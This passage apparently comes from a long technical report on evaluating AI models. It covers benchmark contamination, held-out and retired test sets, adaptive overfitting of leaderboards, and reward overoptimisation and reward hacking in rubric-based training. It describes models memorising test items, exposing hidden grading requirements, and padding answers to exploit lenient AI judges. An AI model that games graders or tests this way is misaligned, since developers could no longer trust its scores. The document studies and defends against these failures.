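Zhang and colleagues used three tests to compare GSM1k with GSM8k. They showed 19 annotators groups of five problems, four from GSM8k and one from GSM1k, and the annotators picked out the GSM1k problem 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen other people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two older models that could not have trained on GSM8k each scored about the same on both sets.

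On this matched set, the worst-affected models scored up to 8 percentage points lower than on GSM8k. Nearly all Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k, as would be expected if they had memorised it, but this explained only about a third of the variation (r² = 0.36). Overfitted models could still reason to some extent. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

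*Excess Separability* (2026), a preprint on detecting contamination, lists other possible reasons for such a gap: imperfect matching, unmeasured extra difficulty, and overfitting to GSM8k's style rather than its questions. The timed test, with only 14 people, could easily have missed a 10% difference in difficulty. But people did slightly better on GSM1k, so extra difficulty is unlikely to explain an 8-point drop.

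In the preprint *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) made matching a formal procedure. They call a matched set written after the original's release a "retro-holdout", and they accept one only if four statistical tests find no significant difference between the two sets at the 5% level. They also built theirs without language models, to match part of TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

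| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Three models that predate TruthfulQA answer both sets | Differences of 1.3, 1.2 and 3.3 points |
| Machine classification | A small language model learns to tell the sets apart | 53.7% correct (chance is 50%) |
| Human judgment | People pick the new question out of three | 31.3% correct (chance is 33.3%) |
| Similarity of meaning | A program compares the questions' meanings with those in random regroupings | No significant difference |

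Some of the 20 models tested scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. GPT-4's gap was 11.1 points.

Requiring four tests is stricter than relying on an author's impression, but a test may show no difference because it had too little data. The difficulty comparisons had margins of error as wide as 8 points, so they could have missed a mismatch half the size of the largest gap. It would be safer to decide in advance how large a mismatch is tolerable, say 3 points, and to collect enough results to rule out anything larger.

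When comparing the anchor tasks with an AI-written set, the developer should test for equal difficulty with models from outside its own model family, because self-bias would make the AI-written tasks look too easy. The developer should also match difficulty only within the kinds of task that both sets contain. Matching the whole mixture would copy the AI's omissions into the anchor set.

### Batches, access and retirement

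After the tasks pass these checks, the developer randomly divides them into batches that differ only by chance. With 1,000 tasks, it could use 500 in each round and seal the other 500. Zhang and colleagues held back a small number of finished problems in case the main set leaked. If a model later does much better on the tasks in use than on the sealed ones, the tasks in use have probably leaked or become unreliable through repeated use.

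Limiting access to anchor tasks matters because nobody can reverse a leak. *M-GATE* (2026), a preprint benchmark of multilingual skills, has a public leaderboard but keeps its test set private, publishing only sample items that it does not score. Testing another company's model means sending it the questions, as Zhang and colleagues had to do, and trusting that company not to train on them. A developer testing its own model avoids this risk, but its test logs could end up in a later training set. It can mark the logs so that its data-collection software excludes them.

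Retirement is easier to enforce if the developer sets the conditions before seeing any scores. Zhang and colleagues committed to publishing GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three open models with separate origins reached 95%. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025), another preprint, describes private batches of questions drawn from recent scientific papers. Each batch is to be added to the public collection when it expires. A program generated the questions and two people reviewed them, so they are not anchor tasks, but the same rotation would work for human-written tasks.

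### Newer held-out and altered tests

The strongest models showed only small drops on GSM1k in 2024, but those results are no longer a reason for confidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 preprint, tested two coding models on 89 public tasks and on altered versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Part of these drops may be because the altered tasks are harder.

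Other evidence in the preprint doesn't depend on equal difficulty. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach, and its hidden grading program checks that each of the four voices stays within a certain range. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges, although the task never mentions them. While solving tasks normally, the model mentioned apparent hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An AI judge counted these mentions, so the figures are less certain than the Bach example. Developers evidently have to protect their grading scripts and rubrics as carefully as their questions.

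The preprint also examined four base models, which have had only their initial training on large amounts of text. After answering one question from a public test, some of them went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, including the reference solutions. Its average score over 20 benchmarks was the highest of the four (85.2), but it fell to the lowest (68.6) when the researchers marked every leaked item wrong. That correction probably goes too far, because a model may be able to solve some of the questions it has memorised.

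Keeping half of a benchmark private doesn't by itself show whether the public half is contaminated. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, published 500 tasks and withheld another 500. Models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public half. The preprint treats these gaps as a signal to investigate, not as evidence of contamination, which is sensible because the public half may be easier. But easier tasks would raise every model's score, so they can't easily explain why the gap averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 3.8 for open-source ones.

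### Linking an old batch to a new one

When a developer replaces a retired batch, the new scores don't continue the old series, because the new tasks may be harder or easier. Exam boards have the same problem whenever they issue a new version of an exam. As *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains, they usually put some of the same items in both versions or have some of the same people take both. (Educational testers call these shared items anchors. Here they are common items, to avoid confusion with anchor tasks in general.)

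Suppose the old and new batches share 100 tasks. An early version of the model scored 70% on the shared tasks and 70% on the rest of the old batch. A later version scored 76% on the shared tasks and 68% on the rest of the new batch. The model gained 6 points on identical tasks, so its slightly lower total score means that the new tasks are harder, not that the model got worse.

Exam boards make this adjustment with a statistical model that puts ability and difficulty on one scale. In its simplest form, the probability that a test-taker with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly is

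P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The analyst estimates each common item's difficulty separately in the two versions, then subtracts the average difference (new minus old) from all the new difficulties to put them on the old scale.

A developer can also link batches by running old versions of its model on the new batch, whereas an exam board can rarely retest past students. The link is weak if too few models are run on both batches. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint, examined METR's switch between two versions of its task-length measure, using the seven models with results on both. If the new version had only multiplied every result by a constant, the slope relating the two on a logarithmic scale would be 1. Costa estimated 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a doubling on the old measure corresponds to a factor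 of about 2.3 on the new one, so part of any apparent acceleration could come from the change of test. With seven models, the analysis can reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. Detecting a 10% departure would take around 31 models.

Linking fails if the common items change. In the example, the later version could score 76% on the 100 common items without any improvement if 20 of them had leaked and it answered all 20 correctly, while still getting 70% of the other 80.

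To find such items, the developer can calculate how far each one has moved relative to those that appear stable:

shift of item j = (new difficulty of j − old difficulty of j) − average change of the stable items

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), a preprint, uses this approach to find questions whose relative difficulty changes in translation. It assumes that the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages are stable, tests every other item for a shift, and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items to 5%. The same calculation can compare two dates instead of two languages. If an item has become far easier than its neighbours, it has probably leaked or the model has learned the particular skill it tests. Either way, the developer should stop using it as a link. The method requires results from many models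 to estimate each item's difficulty. It also fails if most of the common items have leaked, because the leaked items then look normal and the intact ones appear to have become harder.

### How many tasks it takes to detect a gap

Suppose the AI-written set is so large that its sampling error is negligible, and accuracy is near 80%. With n anchor tasks, the standard error of the anchor score is

SE = √(0.8 × 0.2 / n) = 0.4 / √n

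A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a gap as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the test to succeed 80% of the time (80% power), the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting a gap δ equal to 2.80 × SE and solving for n gives

n = (2.80 × 0.4 / δ)² ≈ 1.25 / δ²

| True gap | Anchor tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 125 |
| 5 points | about 500 |
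| 2.5 points | about 2,000 |
| 1 point | about 12,500 |

Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of anchor tasks needed. When the gap is small, the size of the AI-written set matters too. With 10,000 AI-written tasks, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 530 anchor tasks instead of 500. A 1-point gap can't be detected at this level of power with any number of anchor tasks, because the error in the score on the AI-written tasks is already too large.

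In the running example, the gap between the proxy and anchor scores widened by 12 points from the first round to the last. If we treat the four scores as independent, the standard error of that change is about 3 points. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 18 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The 3-point rise on the 500 human-written anchor tasks has a standard error of 2.9 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +9. The model may not have improved on these tasks at all.

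If the developer used the same 500 tasks both times and kept the individual results, it can compare the scores more precisely. A net gain of 15 tasks might mean that the model newly solved 30 and newly failed 15. The rise would then be 2.2 standard errors and statistically significant. If the model newly solved 60 and newly failed 45, the rise would be only 1.5 standard errors. The overall scores are identical in both cases, so the developer needs to have stored the results task by task to tell them apart.

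These calculations also assume that the tasks are independent. If authors write ten questions about each spreadsheet, a model that misreads one spreadsheet may fail all ten. With a correlation of 0.1 between questions on the same spreadsheet, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so 500 questions give only about as much precision as 260 independent ones. Using more spreadsheets with fewer questions each would make the score more precise without adding questions.

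### How repeated use wears out the set

An anchor score is an unbiased estimate only if the developer did not use it to choose the model. Suppose a developer tests 100 candidate versions on 500 anchor tasks and keeps the best one. If every version has a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are independent, the winner will score about 75% by luck. Real versions share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller. But developers also use each score to decide what to try next, so later versions gradually fit those 500 tasks even though nobody trains on them.

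Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets people reuse a held-out set while learning very little about it. It needs a first estimate of each model's score, usually from the training data, along with the held-out set, a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. It works as follows:

1. Add random noise to T to get a working threshold.
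2. When someone submits a model, refuse to answer if the budget has run out.
3. Otherwise, calculate the difference between the model's first estimate and its held-out score, and compare this with the working threshold plus some fresh noise.
4. If the difference is not larger, return the first estimate. The person learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
5. If the difference is larger, return the held-out score with noise added, reduce the budget by one and draw a new working threshold.

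The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. Its scale is 2σ for the working threshold, 4σ for the comparison and σ for the returned score.

Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate can come from any source, so a developer could use the score on AI-written tasks. Suppose the threshold is 5 points and there is little noise. In the first round of the running example, the gap is 2 points, so Thresholdout returns the AI-written score of 70%. In the last round, the gap is 14 points, so it returns roughly 71% and uses one unit of the budget. Once the proxy has drifted this far, nearly every later query will use another unit. Thresholdout therefore works best for detecting occasional errors in a proxy that is usually accurate.

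The accompanying theorem covers m models, each of which someone may choose after seeing all earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true score until the budget runs out, if the number of held-out tasks is at least of the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

The number of models, m, appears only inside logarithms, so it can be very large as long as few models exceed the threshold. But the hidden constants are large. For 100 models, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 55 million held-out tasks. Thresholdout may well work with far fewer, but the theorem gives no guarantee to a developer with 500 tasks.

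Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, made the problem easier by asking for less. A competition leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best entry so far, and they defined its error accordingly:

leaderboard error = the largest value, over all rounds t, of |best true score among the first t models − score displayed at round t|

Their algorithm, the Ladder, displays a new score only if it beats the displayed one by more than a fixed step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. This stops participants from learning anything from small fluctuations. Blum and Hardt compared the Ladder with the method used at the time by Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions. Kaggle reported a rounded score for every entry. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later improved the Ladder by adding noise. The table gives the error after k submissions on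 n test items, leaving out constants.

| Method | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Kaggle's method | grows with √k |
| Ladder | (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) |
| Shaky Ladder | log(k)^(2/5) × log(kn)^(1/5) / n^(2/5) |
| Best that any method could achieve | no lower than √(log k / n) |

The Ladder's guarantee holds for one participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if a participant has M accounts, the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to M. Teams in a company that share their results would have the same effect.

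The Ladder also hides too much to be useful for watching drift. With a step of 5 points, it would display the first anchor score of 68% as 70% and still display 70% in the last round. If the model got worse on the anchor tasks, the displayed score would not change. The Ladder is better suited to choosing between candidate versions than to following a gap over time.

In practice, reusing a test has often done less harm than the worst case allows. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, preprint, September 2026) cites two pieces of evidence. Fresh copies of image-recognition tests largely preserved the relative progress between models, and a review of more than 100 Kaggle competitions found little severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt attribute the limited harm to researchers responding mainly to clear improvements over the previous best, as if a Ladder were already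 in place.

Allouah and Duchi show that this protection can weaken when a benchmark reports several criteria, such as a separate score for each subject. Users can then weight the criteria differently, so many more submissions rank first under some weighting. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set needs to grow only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the test set must grow with √k. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten.

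They also attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule that assigned each question to one of two existing models. After thousands of submissions, the attacker combined the rules that had received good feedback into a final entry by majority vote. The feedback consisted of either new records in the overall score or the subject scores of every entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten in every subject. The researchers counted a false winner whenever the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones.

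The attack produced a false winner in an average of 95.2% of trials when the attacker saw subject scores and 48.5% when the attacker saw only overall records. The difference was largest on HELM Lite (99.2% versus 0.8%) and smallest on LiveBench (88.4% versus 76.0%). None of the final entries ranked first on fresh questions.

These were deliberate attacks with 2,048 or 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. A developer that tests a dozen versions a year faces much less risk than one whose automated system tries thousands of training recipes against the anchor set. Both can reduce the risk by routinely reporting only one overall anchor score and saving the breakdown by task type for occasional investigations.

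### Training towards what the set covers

Hiding scores prevents a developer from fitting a model to particular tasks, but the developer can still specialise in the kinds of task the set contains. Suppose the 500 anchor tasks include budgets and sales reports but no survey data. If the developer learns this and improves the model only on budgets and sales reports, the anchor score will rise because the model really is better at those kinds of task, including new ones. The gap will narrow, but customers with survey data will notice no improvement.

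In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse this as a game between an evaluator, who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer, who may know of others. They prove that if the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, no scoring rule can guarantee that the developer will work on anything outside it. If the evaluator instead draws tasks at random from a private pool, the developer's best strategy is to improve on everything it believes might come up, including tasks the evaluator doesn't know about.

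The argument depends on the developer's beliefs. The more those beliefs differ from what matters in real use, the weaker the guarantee, and every round of testing tells the developer more about the pool. Truong and colleagues bound the resulting loss by a quantity proportional to

kt / (kt + F)

where the evaluator reveals k tasks in each of t rounds and F is the number of tasks that matter. With F = 400, ten rounds of 8 tasks bring the bound to 17% of its maximum, and ten rounds of 32 tasks bring it to 44%. Revealing fewer tasks makes each score noisier, since its variance is roughly proportional to 1/k.

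Truong and colleagues propose continually correcting what the pool covers, using reports of failures in real use and audits of missing areas. In simulations based on results from MMLU-Pro, the loss kept growing without these corrections but peaked and then fell with them. The simulated developers followed the theory's assumptions, so this supports the logic of the model more than any prediction about real companies. Outsiders also can't easily audit private tests, a drawback the theory leaves out.

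In the running example, one company is both evaluator and developer. The people who maintain the anchor set should therefore not share its list of task types with the people who train the model. They should also add new types when customers report failures that the set missed. Each new type needs enough tasks to be useful, because with 50 tasks and accuracy near 80%, the developer can reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more.

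## Tracking a gold score while the proxy is being optimised

A developer usually runs its anchor tasks on a finished version of a model. By then, the proxy score may have kept rising for days after the answers stopped improving. If the developer also computes a gold score at intervals during training, it can see when the two scores diverged and keep the version from just before. It needs the gold score dozens of times per training run, so the score has to be fairly quick and inexpensive to compute. Researchers who study this method therefore mostly use a stronger AI model as the gold judge.

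### The original experiment

The method comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI paper on reward models. A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number estimating how much a person would like an answer. Developers normally train it on human comparisons between pairs of answers, then optimise another model against it.

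Collecting enough human judgments to draw a precise curve would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans to provide the gold score. That model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train the smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, that provided the proxy scores.

They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt, and the answer with the highest proxy score is used. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself so that it writes answers with higher proxy scores.

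To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the KL divergence, which expresses how far the optimised model has moved from the original:

KL = average of ln(probability under the optimised model / probability under the original model), taken over the optimised model's answers

An unchanged model has a KL of 0. A model that is ten times as likely as the original to give each of its answers has a KL of ln 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n sampling, the KL depends only on n:

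KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Let d be the square root of the KL, and let R be the gain in gold score over the original model. The measurements fitted these two formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how quickly the gains wear off. Both depend on the proxy and on the method. The second formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

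The gold score peaks where the slope of R is zero, and any optimisation beyond that peak is overoptimisation. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of β × e^(α/β − 1).

The following best-of-n example uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.2. It also assumes the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d.

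| n | d | Gold score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 2.28 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 1.22 | 3.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 | 4.30 |

The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or about n = 1,400, while the proxy score keeps rising at the same rate. The peak is quite flat, so the developer loses little by stopping somewhat early. With only 100 answers per prompt, the developer would already get 94% of the maximum gain.

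A developer can sometimes predict the peak before reaching it. Dividing the best-of-n formula by d gives R/d = α − βd, a straight line in d. In the example, R/d is 0.76 at n = 10 and 0.62 at n = 100. Without noise, those two points would give both coefficients and place the peak near n = 1,400. Gao and colleagues tested their formula in a similar way. They chose it from results up to n = 1,000, then found that it still predicted the gold score well up to n = 60,000.

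Gold scores were higher when the proxy was larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy was hardly better than chance. When the researchers optimised a 6-billion-parameter model instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, its gold score rose less but peaked at almost the same KL.

They also tried a KL penalty, a common safeguard that lowers the reward as the model moves away from the original. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from the original, measured by KL, than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

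### Why noise alone does not make the gold score fall

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The mildest version is regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score then favours lucky noise as well as quality. If both the gold score and the noise have a normal distribution, the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score p is

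mean gold score + (p − mean proxy score) × V_gold / (V_gold + V_noise)

where V stands for variance. Suppose the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold score, so the fraction is 0.8. An answer 10 points above average on the proxy will be 8 points above average on the gold score, and one 20 points above will be 16 points above. The proxy exaggerates every gain, but the fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold score.

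The gold score can therefore fall only if there is another cause. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The noise could also have a different distribution. If the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors, most of the answers with the highest proxy scores will have those scores because of errors, and their expected quality will drop back towards the average.

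In the running example, the anchor score rose by 3 points while the proxy rose by 15, a ratio of 0.2. If the developer had just chosen between candidate versions by proxy score, noise of this kind could explain that ratio only if its variance were four times that of the versions' real ability. A large gap is therefore weaker evidence of exploitation than a gold score that falls while the proxy rises.

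### What the experiment leaves out

The gold score in this experiment came from a 6-billion-parameter model, so any mistakes that model made counted as correct. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, and also warn that errors shared between reward models could make the results differ from those obtained with human labels.

The proxy also stayed fixed throughout each run, whereas a developer can retrain it on new gold labels as the model changes. Suppose the developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and retrains the proxy before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

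R = k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Retraining then adds βd ln k to the gold score. This gain is calculated from the formula, and the researchers did not test it. It also depends on new gold labels at every stage. A model may rewrite the rubrics between rounds of an endogenous evaluation, but that adds no gold labels, so the developer has no reason to expect the same gain.

How much optimisation a given number of labels can support was another open question, because the 2022 data showed no clear pattern. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a preprint from September, propose that the achievable gain grows in proportion to

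√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL that the developer allows.

Their theory treats the quality of each possible answer as a draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M draws is at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. Limiting the KL to K also caps the gain at √(2K) standard deviations. The gain can't exceed the smaller of these two bounds, so K should grow at the same rate as ln M. Since the KL of best-of-n is close to ln n − 1, ten times as many comparisons should support roughly ten times as large an n. The gain grows very slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

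Aouad and colleagues checked the predicted growth with M using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. With noise-free labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores. For the smallest proxy, growth with ln M fitted almost as well as growth with the square root of ln M (99.0% versus 99.2%), so there is better evidence that the growth is slow than that it takes this exact form. Because they only selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written, the result gives a developer a sense of how much additional labels will help, but not of when to stop a training run.

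### Rubric rewards with a weak and a strong judge

In the spreadsheet example, the reward comes from an AI judge applying a rubric instead of from a reward model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Scale AI, studies this kind of training. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Reward hacking means raising this reward without improving the answers.

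The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts, with automatically generated rubrics. They did each training run twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The panel's unanimous verdicts provided the gold score and were not used in training.

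Their main measure is the exploitation rate, which covers only criteria that the model has just started to satisfy in the training judge's view:

exploitation rate at checkpoint t = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

The sums run over all criteria on 300 test prompts, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint t but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 40 and the panel unanimously rejects 26 of that, the rate is 65%. A criterion that only two panel members reject doesn't count as rejected, so the rate is a cautious estimate of how often the panel disagrees with the training judge.

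| | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel's majority, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The pattern doesn't seem limited to small models. In models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical exploitation rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

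The growth of the exploitation rate is more informative than its level, because a lenient judge credits many unmet criteria from the start, before the model has had any chance to exploit it. Some of the growth may also have a cause other than exploitation. Once real improvement slows, a larger share of the new credits comes from random differences between checkpoints' answers, and the panel may reject more of those. The flat rate under the strong judge is weak evidence against this explanation, since the model trained with that judge also kept improving for longer.

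Better evidence of real harm comes from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about 19% of its gain (based on the preprint's table of scores; its text gives 25%). The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. An AI judge also did the HealthBench grading, but it used the physicians' criteria, which came from outside the training loop. Each set-up had only one training run.

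Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that developers could split a criterion such as "gives the margin of error and explains how it was calculated" into two. AI also did the sorting, with GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, describing each mistake.

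### When the rubric is at fault

A better judge can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. To look for this problem, the researchers compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them.

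| Rating without a rubric (1 to 7) | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Each added claim could satisfy another criterion but could also be wrong, and the number of incorrect claims did rise.

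The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. The models that judged without a rubric had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter accurate answer, which probably helped the original model. On HealthBench prompts, the original won only 57% of the comparisons with a clear result. No human experts compared the two sets of answers.

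Still, a gold judge that applies the same rubric as the training judge can find only the training judge's mistakes, not gaps in the rubric. In the spreadsheet example, if no criterion mentions mixed currencies, a stronger judge will overlook them too. A developer should therefore have the gold judge compare some answers without a rubric, or with one that someone else wrote.

### A warning sign that needs no panel

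Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a diagnostic called the self-internalisation gap, which uses only the model in training. The developer shows the model the rubric, has it write an answer, and measures how probable that same answer would be if the model had not seen the rubric:

gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric)

Each log-probability is an average per token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers used ten answers for each of 300 prompts. If the average is −1.4 without the rubric and −1.0 with it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to write, without the rubric, the kind of answer it would write with it.

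This works only if answers written with the rubric stay good throughout training. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 at every checkpoint, while answers written without the rubric never scored above 0.38.

Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that rise and level off will often correlate strongly, so the position of the peak is more informative. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's score was highest at or near the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop.

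The diagnostic treats the rubric as the target, so it misses any fault in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving up to the last checkpoint, yet the panel, judging without a rubric, rated that checkpoint's answers worse than the original model's. The gap is therefore not an anchor, but measuring it takes fewer resources than obtaining a gold score, and it can help decide when to obtain one.

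### Using two judges throughout training

In the August preprint *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked a proxy score and a gold score on prompts from outside the training data. The proxy score came from GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, and the gold score came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much. Both judges graded the same answers every 20 steps.

In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the gold and proxy scores first rose together. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. In science, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak of 67.5%.

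Yang and colleagues correctly argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain these curves, because it would shift a whole curve without changing its shape. But a judge's bias can change as the answers change. If the gold judge penalises long answers more than people do, its score will fall as answers grow longer, whether or not they get worse. In this case, other evidence suggests that the answers did get worse. Late in the science run, every answer reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

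The preprint proposes a remedy called rubric dropout, which removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that no single criterion is always rewarded. Answers to the same prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, which keeps their rewards comparable, and evaluation always uses the full rubric. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| | Peak gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
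|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, 50% dropout | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, 50% dropout | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but hardly changed the medical peak. Stopping at the peak with the full rubric would have given a better medical result than training on with dropout, and the same is true in science. (A peak is the highest of many noisy scores, so it is slightly flattering.)

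The medical improvement may also be due to chance. Nearly every set-up was run only once, but the researchers ran 50% dropout twice on a 4-billion-parameter medical model. The late gold scores averaged 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% in the single run without dropout. That 3.1-point difference between identical set-ups is larger than dropout's apparent benefit at 8 billion parameters. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

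### Planting a known bias

Nobody knows the true quality of the answers in these experiments, so a falling gold score always allows some doubt. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a June preprint, got round this by building the flaw themselves. Their reward was

proxy score = clean judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer contains a chosen feature, otherwise 0)

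The planted feature was particular words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a certain format. Any growth in the difference between the two scores must come from that feature. The clean judge is still an AI model with its own biases, so the design isolates one known error but does not measure true quality.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each feature on instruction-following tasks and on medical ones. The model learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight runs. To find when this began, they smoothed two signals: the share of high-scoring answers containing the feature and the average gap between the scores. They looked for the first step at which both signals had passed their thresholds, repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds, and reported the most common result with the full range.

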